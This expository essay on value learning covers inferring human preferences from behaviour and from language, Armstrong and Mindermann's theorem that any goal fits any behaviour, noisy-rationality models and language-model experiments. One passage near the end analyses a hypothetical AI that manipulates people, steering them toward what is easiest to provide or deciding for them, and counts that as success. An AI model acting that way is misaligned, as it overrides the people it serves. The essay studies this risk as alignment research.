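# Recovering folk psychology from language to model human preferences

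## The proposal and the argument behind it

People explain and predict one another's behavior by talking about beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that tries to get an AI system to work out what people want, instead of having programmers write its goal by hand. In 2019 Charlie Steiner, who writes on the AI Alignment Forum, asked whether a machine could learn folk psychology from the way people use words, and then use it to work out what people want.

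Steiner began with the example of a person who wants to eat a strawberry. Suppose an AI system has a physical model good enough to predict where the molecules of the fruit and the person will go. Programmers might try to add the desire afterwards, with a few rules that single out the person in the model as an agent who wants things. Steiner argued that this fails because the model, which describes only molecules, would still lack the concepts "eat" and "strawberry". "Eat" groups together many physical processes by what they do for somebody hungry, and a strawberry, in the sense in which anyone wants one, is a thing that a person can pick, buy and put in their mouth.

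*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) set out the approach under attack and explained why researchers would want machines to learn goals at all. Bill Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that a machine should act to bring about recognisable signs of human happiness. Soares pointed out that the best way to score well on such a goal is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happy people. As one alternative, Soares sketched a system that marks off part of its world-model as the "model of the operator", extracts preferences from that part by explicit rules, and uses them to rate outcomes. Soares also described how this could fail. Programmers might train a system to produce diamond, labelling its training data by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If the system then moves to a better physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons,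 it may find no carbon atoms anywhere and so have no basis for ranking outcomes. The problem is worse for a desire for a strawberry, since no physics ever had strawberries among its basic objects.

### Stances and levels

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the vocabulary for what the physical model lacks. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, or "stances", that somebody playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move. A player taking the physical stance would trace energy through the circuits to the move, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. A player taking the design stance ignores the physics, assumes that every part works as designed, and follows the program's instructions. A player taking the intentional stance asks what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the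 computer has about the board. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for anyone to predict except from the intentional stance.

Dennett considers the choice of stance practical, and one person can switch stances when moving from opponent to repairer. Even so, beliefs and desires are not just whatever an observer fancies. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's later work, retells a thought experiment about Martians who can predict human society particle by particle without ever treating anybody as wanting anything. Dennett argues that these Martians would miss something, because beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do. The patterns are simple, and an observer can use them to predict a great deal, but only by taking the intentional stance can the observer see them.

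Taking the stance means assuming that the agent is rational, because beliefs help predict what an agent will do only if it acts sensibly on them. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first revise their guess about what the other person knew or wanted (he must not have heard) and question the person's rationality only later. An observer therefore has to assume beliefs to infer desires from behaviour, and assume desires to infer beliefs. Dennett accepted this circularity and said that only three things constrain the guesses: the needs of survival, the regularities of behaviour, and faith that natural selection has designed the creature well. These constraints give little help in working out more specific preferences, such as which career a friend would prefer.

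The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists "the intentional stance" as one of several names for folk psychology. But folk psychology is how people actually read minds, quirks included, while Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy that any predictor can apply to anything, including a mouse or a thermostat. On the standard account in the encyclopedia, reading minds requires at least the abilities to attribute attitudes such as belief and desire, to attribute their contents (what the person believes or desires), and to grasp how the attitudes fit together. Steiner's "artificial intentional stance" would be a machine's ability to think about humans the way humans do. Dennett could justify the stance by its success at prediction, but Steiner's proposal needs a different justification, because a sufficiently powerful AI system, like Dennett's Martians,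 may predict people better without it.

Moving from one stance to another changes a description's level of abstraction, meaning which details it keeps and which it merges. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines a level as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of which feature of the thing it represents. A traffic light in Rome may need only one observable, colour, with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford, the range needs a fourth value because the lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle. An engineer who has to build the light would rather use wavelengths. Similarly, a wine taster attends to acidity and a buyer to price and vintage. Floridi treats Dennett's three stances as levels of this kind, and complains that Dennett, like others who work with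 such schemes, assumes a level is the right one without justifying the choice.

### Why abstractions spread

In a companion post, *The AI is the model*, Steiner moved the example to a gym. Even a system with a good human-style model of Charlie needs a human-style "go" and a human-style "gym" to represent that Charlie wants to go to the gym. In Steiner's words, "Abstraction is contagious". A list of atomic positions would not be enough, because Charlie does not want any particular arrangement of atoms. He would still want to go if the gym got new treadmills, but not if the owner turned the building into a warehouse, even if the walls stayed where they were.

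Steiner borrowed the word "umwelt" for the result from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. An organism's umwelt is the world as the organism models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature. People's umwelten differ too. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, but an experienced thief may see it as something to get around. An artificial intentional stance therefore has to cover both a person and their whole umwelt.

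Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) express a related claim mathematically in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a person's reward function from their actions. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. The standard method estimates $P(R \mid \zeta)$, the probability of a reward function $R$ given an observed path $\zeta$, and assumes that the person plans with a correct picture $T$ of what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues instead estimate $P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta)$, where $\tilde{T}$ is the simplified picture that the person actually plans with.

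Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery stands in a closed courtyard, and the only way in leads through a building that Alice does not know is unlocked. She goes to the fast-food place, and an observer who ignores her picture of the city concludes that she likes it better. Rane and colleagues simulated such cases in three small grid mazes. When the simulated walker did not understand the shortcuts, the standard method confidently picked the wrong favourite. The joint method picked the right one, although the walker had reached it in only one maze of the three. They also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the person's picture:

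$$\frac{\gamma \cdot |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards, $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward, and the last factor is the biggest gap, over all situations $s$ and actions $a$, between the true and the imagined consequences. With rewards of at most 1, the fraction is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. So when a person plans far ahead, an observer who slightly misunderstands how they see the world can be badly wrong about what they want.

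This supports a weaker claim than Steiner's. Alice and her observer share one grid and disagree only about which squares she can walk through, whereas a system that models molecules may have nothing in its model that corresponds to "bakery". *The Pointers Problem*, another post on the Alignment Forum, discusses that harder case. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. Some of those things may not exist, since a person can care whether ghosts are happy. A machine that adopts the person's model also adopts its errors, but if the machine keeps its own model, the person's values may not refer to anything in it.

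### Why language

Steiner turned to language after other approaches had failed. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) looks back on a design in which one algorithm learns to predict the world, a second learns from labelled examples which states of the world are good, and the system steers towards those states. But too many concepts fit any set of examples, and the best fit is "the things the humans would give as examples", including their mistakes. A system taught to recognise strawberries this way might count a plastic one that people would mistake for real. Steiner wanted human concepts to be easy for the machine to learn and alien ones to be hard. A visitor using gestures and broken Latin could get an ancient Roman to pick out horses, because the Roman already has the concept. Teaching the Roman to pick out potassium-40 would take a long time, even though it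 is physically much simpler than a horse.

Training a system to predict accurately does not produce this bias towards human concepts, since the most accurate model may be the Martians' model. Steiner suspected that also limiting the system's computation would not produce it either. The limit would force the system to use a simplified model, but people's own psychological theories have changed over history, so more than one simplified model works, and the system could settle on an inhuman one. The information about human concepts therefore has to come from people.

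People have recorded most of their folk psychology in language. A sentence such as "Charlie wants to go to the gym" already picks out a person, an attitude and its object at a particular level of abstraction. Later in 2019 Steiner considered whether a system that learned to use such sentences, and to connect them with its model of the world, would also learn that level of abstraction. Steiner had in mind training one internal representation on both text and sensory data. Learning the intentional stance from language means accepting that the good levels of abstraction are those people already use when they speak. Steiner asked whether we want that, and answered "maybe".

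Steiner also pointed out that a machine can hold a decent conversation without modelling anybody as an agent, so fluency is little evidence that it does. The method looked promising to Steiner for turning Charlie's wish into sensible actions, but Steiner doubted that it would model people the way they want to be modelled. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, whereas Steiner treated it as one option among several.

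### The argument in six premises

Steiner's posts leave much of the supporting argument implicit. Spelled out, it needs six premises to reach the conclusion that a system could learn from text what people want, and act on it:

1. Behaviour alone does not fix a person's preferences, so a learner needs the assumptions that people use to interpret each other.
2. People share these assumptions closely enough.
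3. Text contains the assumptions, and training on text recovers them.
4. What training recovers gives people's preferences correctly.
5. Language describes people at the right level of abstraction.
6. A system can tie the recovered concepts to the world and let them guide its actions without the concepts losing their meaning.

The case for premise 1 comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is the biased process that turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that the same behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. To choose between the candidates, a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a person's goal or mistake. Observation alone cannot supply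 these. They also support premise 2 by arguing that people judge one another irrational and often agree about it, which they could not do without shared normative assumptions.

The best-known argument for premise 3 is in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It is trained only on documents, without access to the minds of the people who wrote them. But those people wrote with goals, and Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the writer. For example, a letter of complaint and a letter of thanks may open with the same sentence, and a model that has inferred the writer's goal will predict the next sentence better. When Steiner considered simply asking the early language model GPT-2 what the human wants, in 2019, nobody could say much about how well this would work, but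 experimenters can now measure it.

Premise 4 is a separate claim, because a system could recover folk psychology perfectly even if folk psychology were wrong about people. A visitor could learn a village's whole theory of illness from its conversation without learning what makes the villagers ill. Premise 5 also requires folk psychology to be detailed enough to predict people's choices. "She wants to be healthy" can be true of a patient but too general for a doctor to know which of two treatments she would choose.

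Evidence can settle much of this. Surveys and experiments can test whether people share their assumptions and whether training on text recovers them, and the claim about behaviour rests on a proof and on the fact that people do not plan perfectly. Premise 6 is largely an engineering question. It involves grounding, the link between a word or internal concept and the things in the world it stands for, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure that tracks a goal to stop tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure. It also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide what still counts as "a good life" in circumstances that no speaker of the language has met.

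Premise 4 is mixed in the same way. Researchers can test whether a model predicts what people choose, or what they say they want. But when a dieter says they want to avoid cake and then eats it, no test can determine whether the statement or the choice is their preference.

Premise 5 is mainly about what we should want. Predictive accuracy cannot decide it, because with enough computing power the most accurate predictions would come from modelling molecules. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption. This applies to text as much as to behaviour. A system might learn from enough text at which level people describe one another, but people have to decide on other grounds whether it should use that level when it acts for them.

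## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

The argument's first premise is that a learner cannot work out what people want just by watching them. Economists have often proceeded as if it could. Under the theory of revealed preference, a customer who chooses a ham and cheese pizza over a bubblegum and pineapple one prefers ham and cheese. This works well enough for pizza because the economist assumes that people choose what they want. But people often fail to get what they want, and someone who misses a train did not necessarily want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could still learn without the economist's assumption.

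### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their model places a person in a set of states $S$ with a set of possible actions $A$, and the observer knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The proof uses two new terms, policy and compatible pair, and makes reward function and planner exact:

- A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. It is a complete description of what the person would do in any situation.
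- A reward function $R$ gives each combination of state and action a number between -1 and 1.
- A planner $p$ takes in a reward function and returns a policy.
- A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$, in other words if somebody with those goals and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what this person does.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption makes the result stronger, because an observer who can already predict every action has nothing left to learn from watching.

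For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$, namely the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Suppose a woman eats cake every evening. She may love cake, loathe it, or care only about the fortunes of a football club. A planner that outputs "eat cake" whatever the goal is consistent with all three. Behaviour also gives no reason to reject any planner that produces the policy under some reward function.

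Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, does not change which option is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another that remains even when the observer knows the planner, the consequences of each action and how heavily the person weighs the future. Behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a "potential", roughly a bonus for reaching a state and an offsetting penalty for leaving it. These ambiguities are tolerable because rescaling preserves the person's ranking of outcomes, and watching ideal planners in enough different environments removes the other gaps. An unknown planner is a worse problem because observing more environments does not resolve the ambiguity, however many are added.

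A machine that acts on a wrong guess can also do a lot of damage. The regret of a policy is the total reward that the best possible policy would have earned, minus what this one earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied a machine that sees its reward only through a channel that may falsify it. In the present case, the person's behaviour plays the part of the falsified signal. Whatever policy $\pi$ the machine follows,

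$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The proof pairs each reward function $R$ with its negative. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest total rewards that any policy can get under $R$. A machine that gets $v$ under $R$ gets $-v$ under $-R$, where the highest possible total is $-m$. Its regret is therefore $M - v$ if $R$ is the true reward function and $v - m$ if $-R$ is. These add up to $M - m$, the largest possible regret under $R$, so at least one of them is at least half of $M - m$. Choosing the $R$ with the largest $M - m$ gives the bound.

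Suppose a machine must serve either cake or fruit to someone who values one at 1 and the other at -1, and the machine has no information about which the person prefers. If it serves cake, its regret is 0 or 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever the person prefers, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

### Why simple explanations do not help

Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and they seldom worry anybody, because the usual remedy is Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and a scientist picks a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that the remedy fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Three absurd accounts of a person turn out to be among the shortest available:

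- The indifferent planner with zero reward, $(p_\pi, 0)$. The person wants nothing at all and follows the policy anyway.
- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did, $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action that the policy prescribes and 0 to every other. On this account, she has never made a mistake in her life.
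- The negation of both, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, where the planner $-p$ does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. She now picks whatever she wants least, every time.

All three are compatible with $\pi$. In the last, the two minus signs cancel, so the person whose goals and planning are both reversed behaves exactly like the greedy one.

They are short for the following reason. Start with any program that outputs a compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the sensible one that a friend of the person would give. One more instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$", turns it into a program for the policy. A few further lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. So for every compatible pair,

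$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

and likewise for the other two, where $K$ is complexity and $c$ is the length of the added lines. The sensible account can therefore beat the absurd ones by at most $c$. How big $c$ is depends on the programming language, and somebody could rig a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which such simple operations take few symbols.

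The same trick also produces $(-p, -R)$, which is more worrying than the three absurd pairs. It is compatible whenever $(p, R)$ is, and it is only one short instruction longer. So even if a learner found the right account of a person, an account on which the person wants the exact opposite would be nearly as simple. If the learner halves its confidence for each extra bit of length, an opposite account three bits longer would still get an eighth of the weight of the true one.

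Occam's razor also fails under other measures of simplicity. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent planner is still as simple as before, and so are the other two under one extra technical assumption. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not rule out a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's does not rule out the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs, but it allows a new one whose planner is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

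### What they proved and what they argued

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but the preceding argument does not show this. In their Conjecture 9, they propose that a "reasonable" pair, one that fits human judgements about what is rational, is not close to the minimum complexity. This would be hard to prove because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

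The conjecture could be false if the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by representing their real goals and biases and combining them. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so the shortest program for each would then also contain the sensible pair, plus a few extra lines. A learner that searched programs from shortest to longest would therefore find the right pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three qualitative arguments against this. First, biases are complicated to describe. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person has to include how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need no such detail, because two of them count no behaviour as a mistake and the third counts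 all of it as one. Second, splitting behaviour into goals and errors involves choices that the behaviour does not determine. Cultures make the split differently, and people within one culture disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, is rational. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple procedure for a very long time without finding one.

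These arguments differ in strength. The detail about biases shows that the sensible account is long, but a complete description of human behaviour is also enormously long, and the conjecture is about which is longer. The failed search is weak evidence as well. Physicists have not finished their search for the laws of nature either, and few people conclude that they are wrong to prefer simple theories. The point about judges is stronger. If two people who know the same facts about what somebody does can still disagree about what was a mistake, then each must be relying on something besides the behaviour.

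One reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, made a similar complaint about a draft, calling the assumption of complexity strong and unjustified. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation, but still thought that the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues and that the main new contribution was the result about simplicity.

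Armstrong later made the case more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, so the extra information must come from another source. A companion post, *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, counts the missing information in a small example. A woman bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules reward honest bids. The auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then offers milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". She bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, she bids €40 and €20 respectively.

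Six accounts of what she wants fit her bids equally well. The most obvious is that she prefers milk chocolate and the number biases her bids by €10. But she may instead get €10 worth of pleasure from naming a price close to a number she has just heard, in which case she has no bias. She may also prefer dark chocolate but bid €10 more for anything called "sweet" and €10 less for anything called "sour", because the words have pleasant and unpleasant associations. Or she may prefer dark chocolate but really enjoy it less when somebody calls it sour. Either explanation of the number's effect can be combined with any of the three explanations of her taste, which gives the six accounts. Choosing among them takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain, and anyone buying her a present would need some of that information.

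Letting the woman choose the number herself would give more evidence about why she echoes it, but would not settle the question. If she enjoys echoing numbers, she should pick 0 and get her chocolate cheaply, whereas if she knows that numbers sway her, she might pick what the chocolate is really worth to her. But Armstrong argues that someone determined to call her fully rational can always add another reward, this time for picking numbers near her true valuation when asked. We find that contrived only because we already assume that people care about money, want more of it and are fairly good at getting it. Those assumptions are true of people, but a machine would have to acquire them.

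Premise 1 holds even if Conjecture 9 is false. In that case, a learner that favours simple explanations might find the right account, but favouring simplicity would itself be an assumption that doesn't come from the person's behaviour, and the opposite account would be almost as simple.

### Cake on seven evenings out of ten

In practice, researchers who infer preferences from behaviour do assume a planner, and the usual one is noisily rational. It chooses better options more often than worse ones, with a fixed formula for the errors. For a choice between cake and fruit, the formula is

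$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{e^{\,b R(\text{cake})}}{e^{\,b R(\text{cake})} + e^{\,b R(\text{fruit})}}$$

The number $b$ measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At $b = 0$ they choose at random, and when $b$ is large they almost always pick the option they prefer.

Suppose that somebody takes cake over fruit on 7 evenings out of 10. Dividing the probability of cake by the probability of fruit gives $e^{\,b(R(\text{cake}) - R(\text{fruit}))} = 7/3$. Taking logarithms,

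$$R(\text{cake}) - R(\text{fruit}) = \frac{\ln(7/3)}{b} \approx \frac{0.85}{b}$$

The evenings fix the product of $b$ and the preference, and nothing about either alone.

| Assumed $b$ | Implied preference | The person on this account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cake, by 0.85 | likes cake rather more, and often slips |
| -1 | fruit, by 0.85 | likes fruit rather more, and usually takes the other thing |
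| 0.1 | cake, by 8.5 | adores cake, and chooses almost at random |

A negative $b$ describes somebody who chooses worse options more often than better ones, so the name "noisily rational" only loosely fits. It corresponds to the reversed planner. All three rows predict cake on 70% of evenings, so watching for another year would measure the 70% more precisely but would not favour any row over the others.

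The difference between 0.85 and 8.5 would only be a change of units if $b$ were the same for everything the person did, but people choose some things carefully and others at the end of a tiring day. Suppose an assistant has learnt from the person's more careful choices that fitting into a wedding suit is worth 3 on the same scale, and that eating cake every evening would rule it out. If $b = 1$ for the evening choices, cake is worth 0.85 and the assistant should keep it out of the house, but if $b = 0.1$, cake is worth 8.5 and the assistant should buy more.

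Now the person says, "I keep giving in." Any competent speaker of English takes this to mean that they want to eat fruit, that the cake is a lapse, and that they regret it. On that reading, the rows with $b = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ are both wrong about the preference. A negative $b$ gets the direction right but is still a poor description, because it implies that the more the person cared, the more reliably they would choose wrongly. A more natural model adds a temptation $t$ that pushes towards cake whatever the person's preference, so that the evenings fix $b(R(\text{cake}) - R(\text{fruit})) + t = 0.85$. If $b$ is 1 and the person prefers fruit by 1, then $t$ is 1.85. The listener can learn from the remark that the person prefers fruit, which ten evenings of watching could not show, but not the sizes of $b$, $t$ or the preference.

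To an observer with no assumptions, though, the remark is one more piece of behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would make the person say "I keep giving in", just as some planner would make them choose cake. The remark is evidence of what the person wants only if the listener assumes something about when people say such things. Suppose the listener starts out undecided, and assumes that 60% of people who want fruit but lapse would say it, against 10% of contented cake eaters. The odds that the person wants fruit become 6 to 1. A listener who assumes that contented cake eaters say it just as often, to seem ashamed in front of their hosts, learns nothing from it.

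Even calling the choices "errors" is open to dispute. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their interpretation with that of computer scientists. In the economists' interpretation, the chooser never errs. Each option has some extra appeal that the chooser can see and the observer cannot, so the choices only look random to the observer. The formula is the same whether the person slipped on the three fruit evenings or the strawberries were unusually good.

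Inferring what people want by assuming they are noisily rational planners often works. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Google Maps that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16% to 24%. Drivers make many trips and can usually tell a good route from a bad one, so the assumption is close to the truth. The assumption works less well when people err systematically. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations with several kinds of biased chooser. One is a walker who sees at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. An observer who assumes the walker is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of planner reduced the accuracy of the inference far more than the biases themselves did.

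*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that overestimating $b$ makes a robot overconfident, because it treats people's slips as strong evidence. Suppose someone who prefers fruit to cake by 1 has cake one evening. If fruit is the true preference, a robot that assumes $b = 1$ gives that choice a probability of 27%, and one that assumes $b = 5$ gives it 0.7%. After this one slip, the second robot is therefore nearly certain that the person prefers cake. Underestimating $b$ did less harm.

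The same formula is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which companies train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers normally use one value of $b$ for all feedback, and proposes adjusting it so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which judgements are likely to be biased.

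The less an observer assumes about how a person chooses, the less the observer can conclude from that person's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what works. If the observer assumes only that the person's regret per decision shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can learn the person's favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how the person ranks the others. Assuming that the person is noisily rational gives the observer guarantees about the whole reward function. But a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, which few people know while they are still learning.

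### What people assume about each other

The same behaviour can fit different preferences, so inferring what a person wants also requires normative assumptions. One such assumption is that people who say they keep giving in to temptation usually mean it. Another is that a bidder who offers more after hearing a high number was influenced by it, rather than having a preference for repeating numbers.

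The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Since people nevertheless agree in their judgements of each other, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share such assumptions and did not learn them from observation. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem only rules out deriving the assumptions from behaviour. A child might learn how to interpret people by copying the adults around her, as long as she was disposed to trust what they told her about what other people want. Agreement also doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, since people could share mistaken ones.

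Without assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, a machine could not distinguish helping people from manipulating them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a manipulative advertisement that leads people to buy a product. If a machine assumes that these people are fully rational, it will infer that they like the product. But their behaviour is also compatible with their never having wanted it and being rational except when such an advertisement works on them. A machine that can influence people has an incentive to favour the first explanation, because it can then steer them towards whatever is easiest to provide and count that as success. This incentive to influence people would remain even if the machine had correct information about their preferences. If people pursue their own goals badly, the machine could serve those goals better by making decisions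 for them.

### Kasparov's queen

Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng in 2000, was not much troubled by the theorem. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he granted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov might logically have wanted to lose every game he played. For that to be true, Kasparov's decision-making would have to be so reversed that he kept finding good moves by accident, and his attempts to look unhappy after winning would have to come out as joy. Russell connected the idea with the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on "radical interpretation", and rejected it because it makes the word "preference" meaningless. Nobody could sensibly maintain that a player who resigns whenever he has an obvious checkmate in one move wants to win.

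Russell's alternative is to start from choices that need no calculation. Somebody who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money, and it would be "daft" to suppose that they want the coal but are too stupid to pick it up. An observer can work back from such cases to harder ones by assuming only what Russell called minimal rationality, which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Russell did not think people are perfectly rational. Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo because he could not work out the winning moves, but an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

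Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption, and Russell said of Armstrong, "I don't think we radically disagree." They differ over how much must be assumed. Russell's small assumption immediately rules out the reversed Kasparov, but it is less useful for the cake example. Choosing between cake and fruit takes no calculation, so by Russell's rule the person prefers cake, but the remark about giving in is a reason to doubt this. Russell listed weakness of will among the ways in which people depart from rationality, so the rule needs an exception for temptation and a way to recognise it. Russell's appeal to the meaning of "preference" also relies on how English speakers use the word, which is part of the folk psychology that Steiner wanted a machine to learn.

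Armstrong replied in 2023, in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. By then the example was a particular game that Kasparov won against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose it, but pointed out that a rational player can win while trying to lose. Armstrong had tried to lose at chess to a young daughter, to give her some confidence without making it obvious, and had sometimes won because she did not see the trick left open for her. Kasparov surely wanted to win when playing in public for $700,000, but he probably would not do his best against his small daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know that people care about only one of these two kinds of coloured paper, and Armstrong argued that a machine does not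 automatically have this knowledge.

### Evidence from brains and evolution

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a learner might need a different kind of evidence rather than normative assumptions. Because natural selection produced humans in a particular environment, we would expect their goals to relate to survival and reproduction, and their imperfect ways of deciding to be efficient in that environment. The theorem does not rule out such evidence, because it concerns only what follows from a policy.

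Armstrong and Mindermann had considered both evolution and the internal workings of the brain. They thought that studying how minds save effort might one day show which planners are likely, but objected that the approach treats human goals as roughly what evolution selects for, which they certainly are not. Evolution can explain why people crave sugar and why they want to stay healthy, but not which of these desires the cake eater should count as a temptation.

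In one example of how evidence from inside the head could help, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money, have worked out the odds from the cards, and expect to win. Or she may want Bob himself, have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens, and call so that he can win a large pot and feel clever. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure Alice follows would see whether it depends on the cards or on Bob's confidence, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

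This does break the tie, and detailed enough knowledge of the brain could well rule out the three absurd pairs. A neuroscientist who found nothing in the brain that turns each goal into its opposite would have good grounds for rejecting the reversed planner. But we can read Alice's procedure only because its variables have names such as "probability of winning", and nothing in a brain is labelled. Even with labels, the cake eater's brain would presumably contain both a pull towards cake and a resolution to avoid it. Anatomy could show how the two compete, but somebody would still have to decide which of them a helpful machine should serve.

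### Assumptions from text

The main claim of Armstrong's 2023 post was that language models had already learned the missing assumptions. People often write about what others wanted and what mistakes they made. A model trained on that writing should be able to infer what somebody wanted from a description of what they did.

Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, a now outdated model. One prompt described Kasparov playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moving his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, and asked whether he really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, citing the money and the prestige. A second prompt had him make the same move against his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage to play. GPT-3 then answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning. Both answers are sensible, but a handful of prompts is only anecdotal evidence,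 and the second prompt revealed much of the answer by mentioning that he was trying to encourage her. Researchers have since measured far more thoroughly how well language models infer preferences.

One reader repeated the test and got the same answers from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The original davinci model, trained only to predict text, produced "a huge range of creative but unhelpful" replies. This comparison doesn't show whether the original model had already learned the assumptions from text and the feedback only taught it to answer questions, or whether the people who rated its answers supplied some of the assumptions. As the reader observed, OpenAI chose those people and their instructions, and could have chosen others.

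Another reader doubted that text contains enough of the right sentences. Statements of the form "she did X, so her goal must have been Y" are rare, and those that exist are incomplete, because goals are hard to put into words. Behaviour is easier to describe. The reader therefore suggested running the model the other way, asking how somebody with a given goal would behave and then working backwards:

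$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The first factor on the right serves as a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann had pointed out that calculating it requires first specifying which planners are likely, and here the model would infer that from how people write about each other. The reader acknowledged that this suggestion has difficulties, since people's actual reward functions may be too complicated to express in a sentence, and several goals may still explain the same behaviour equally well.

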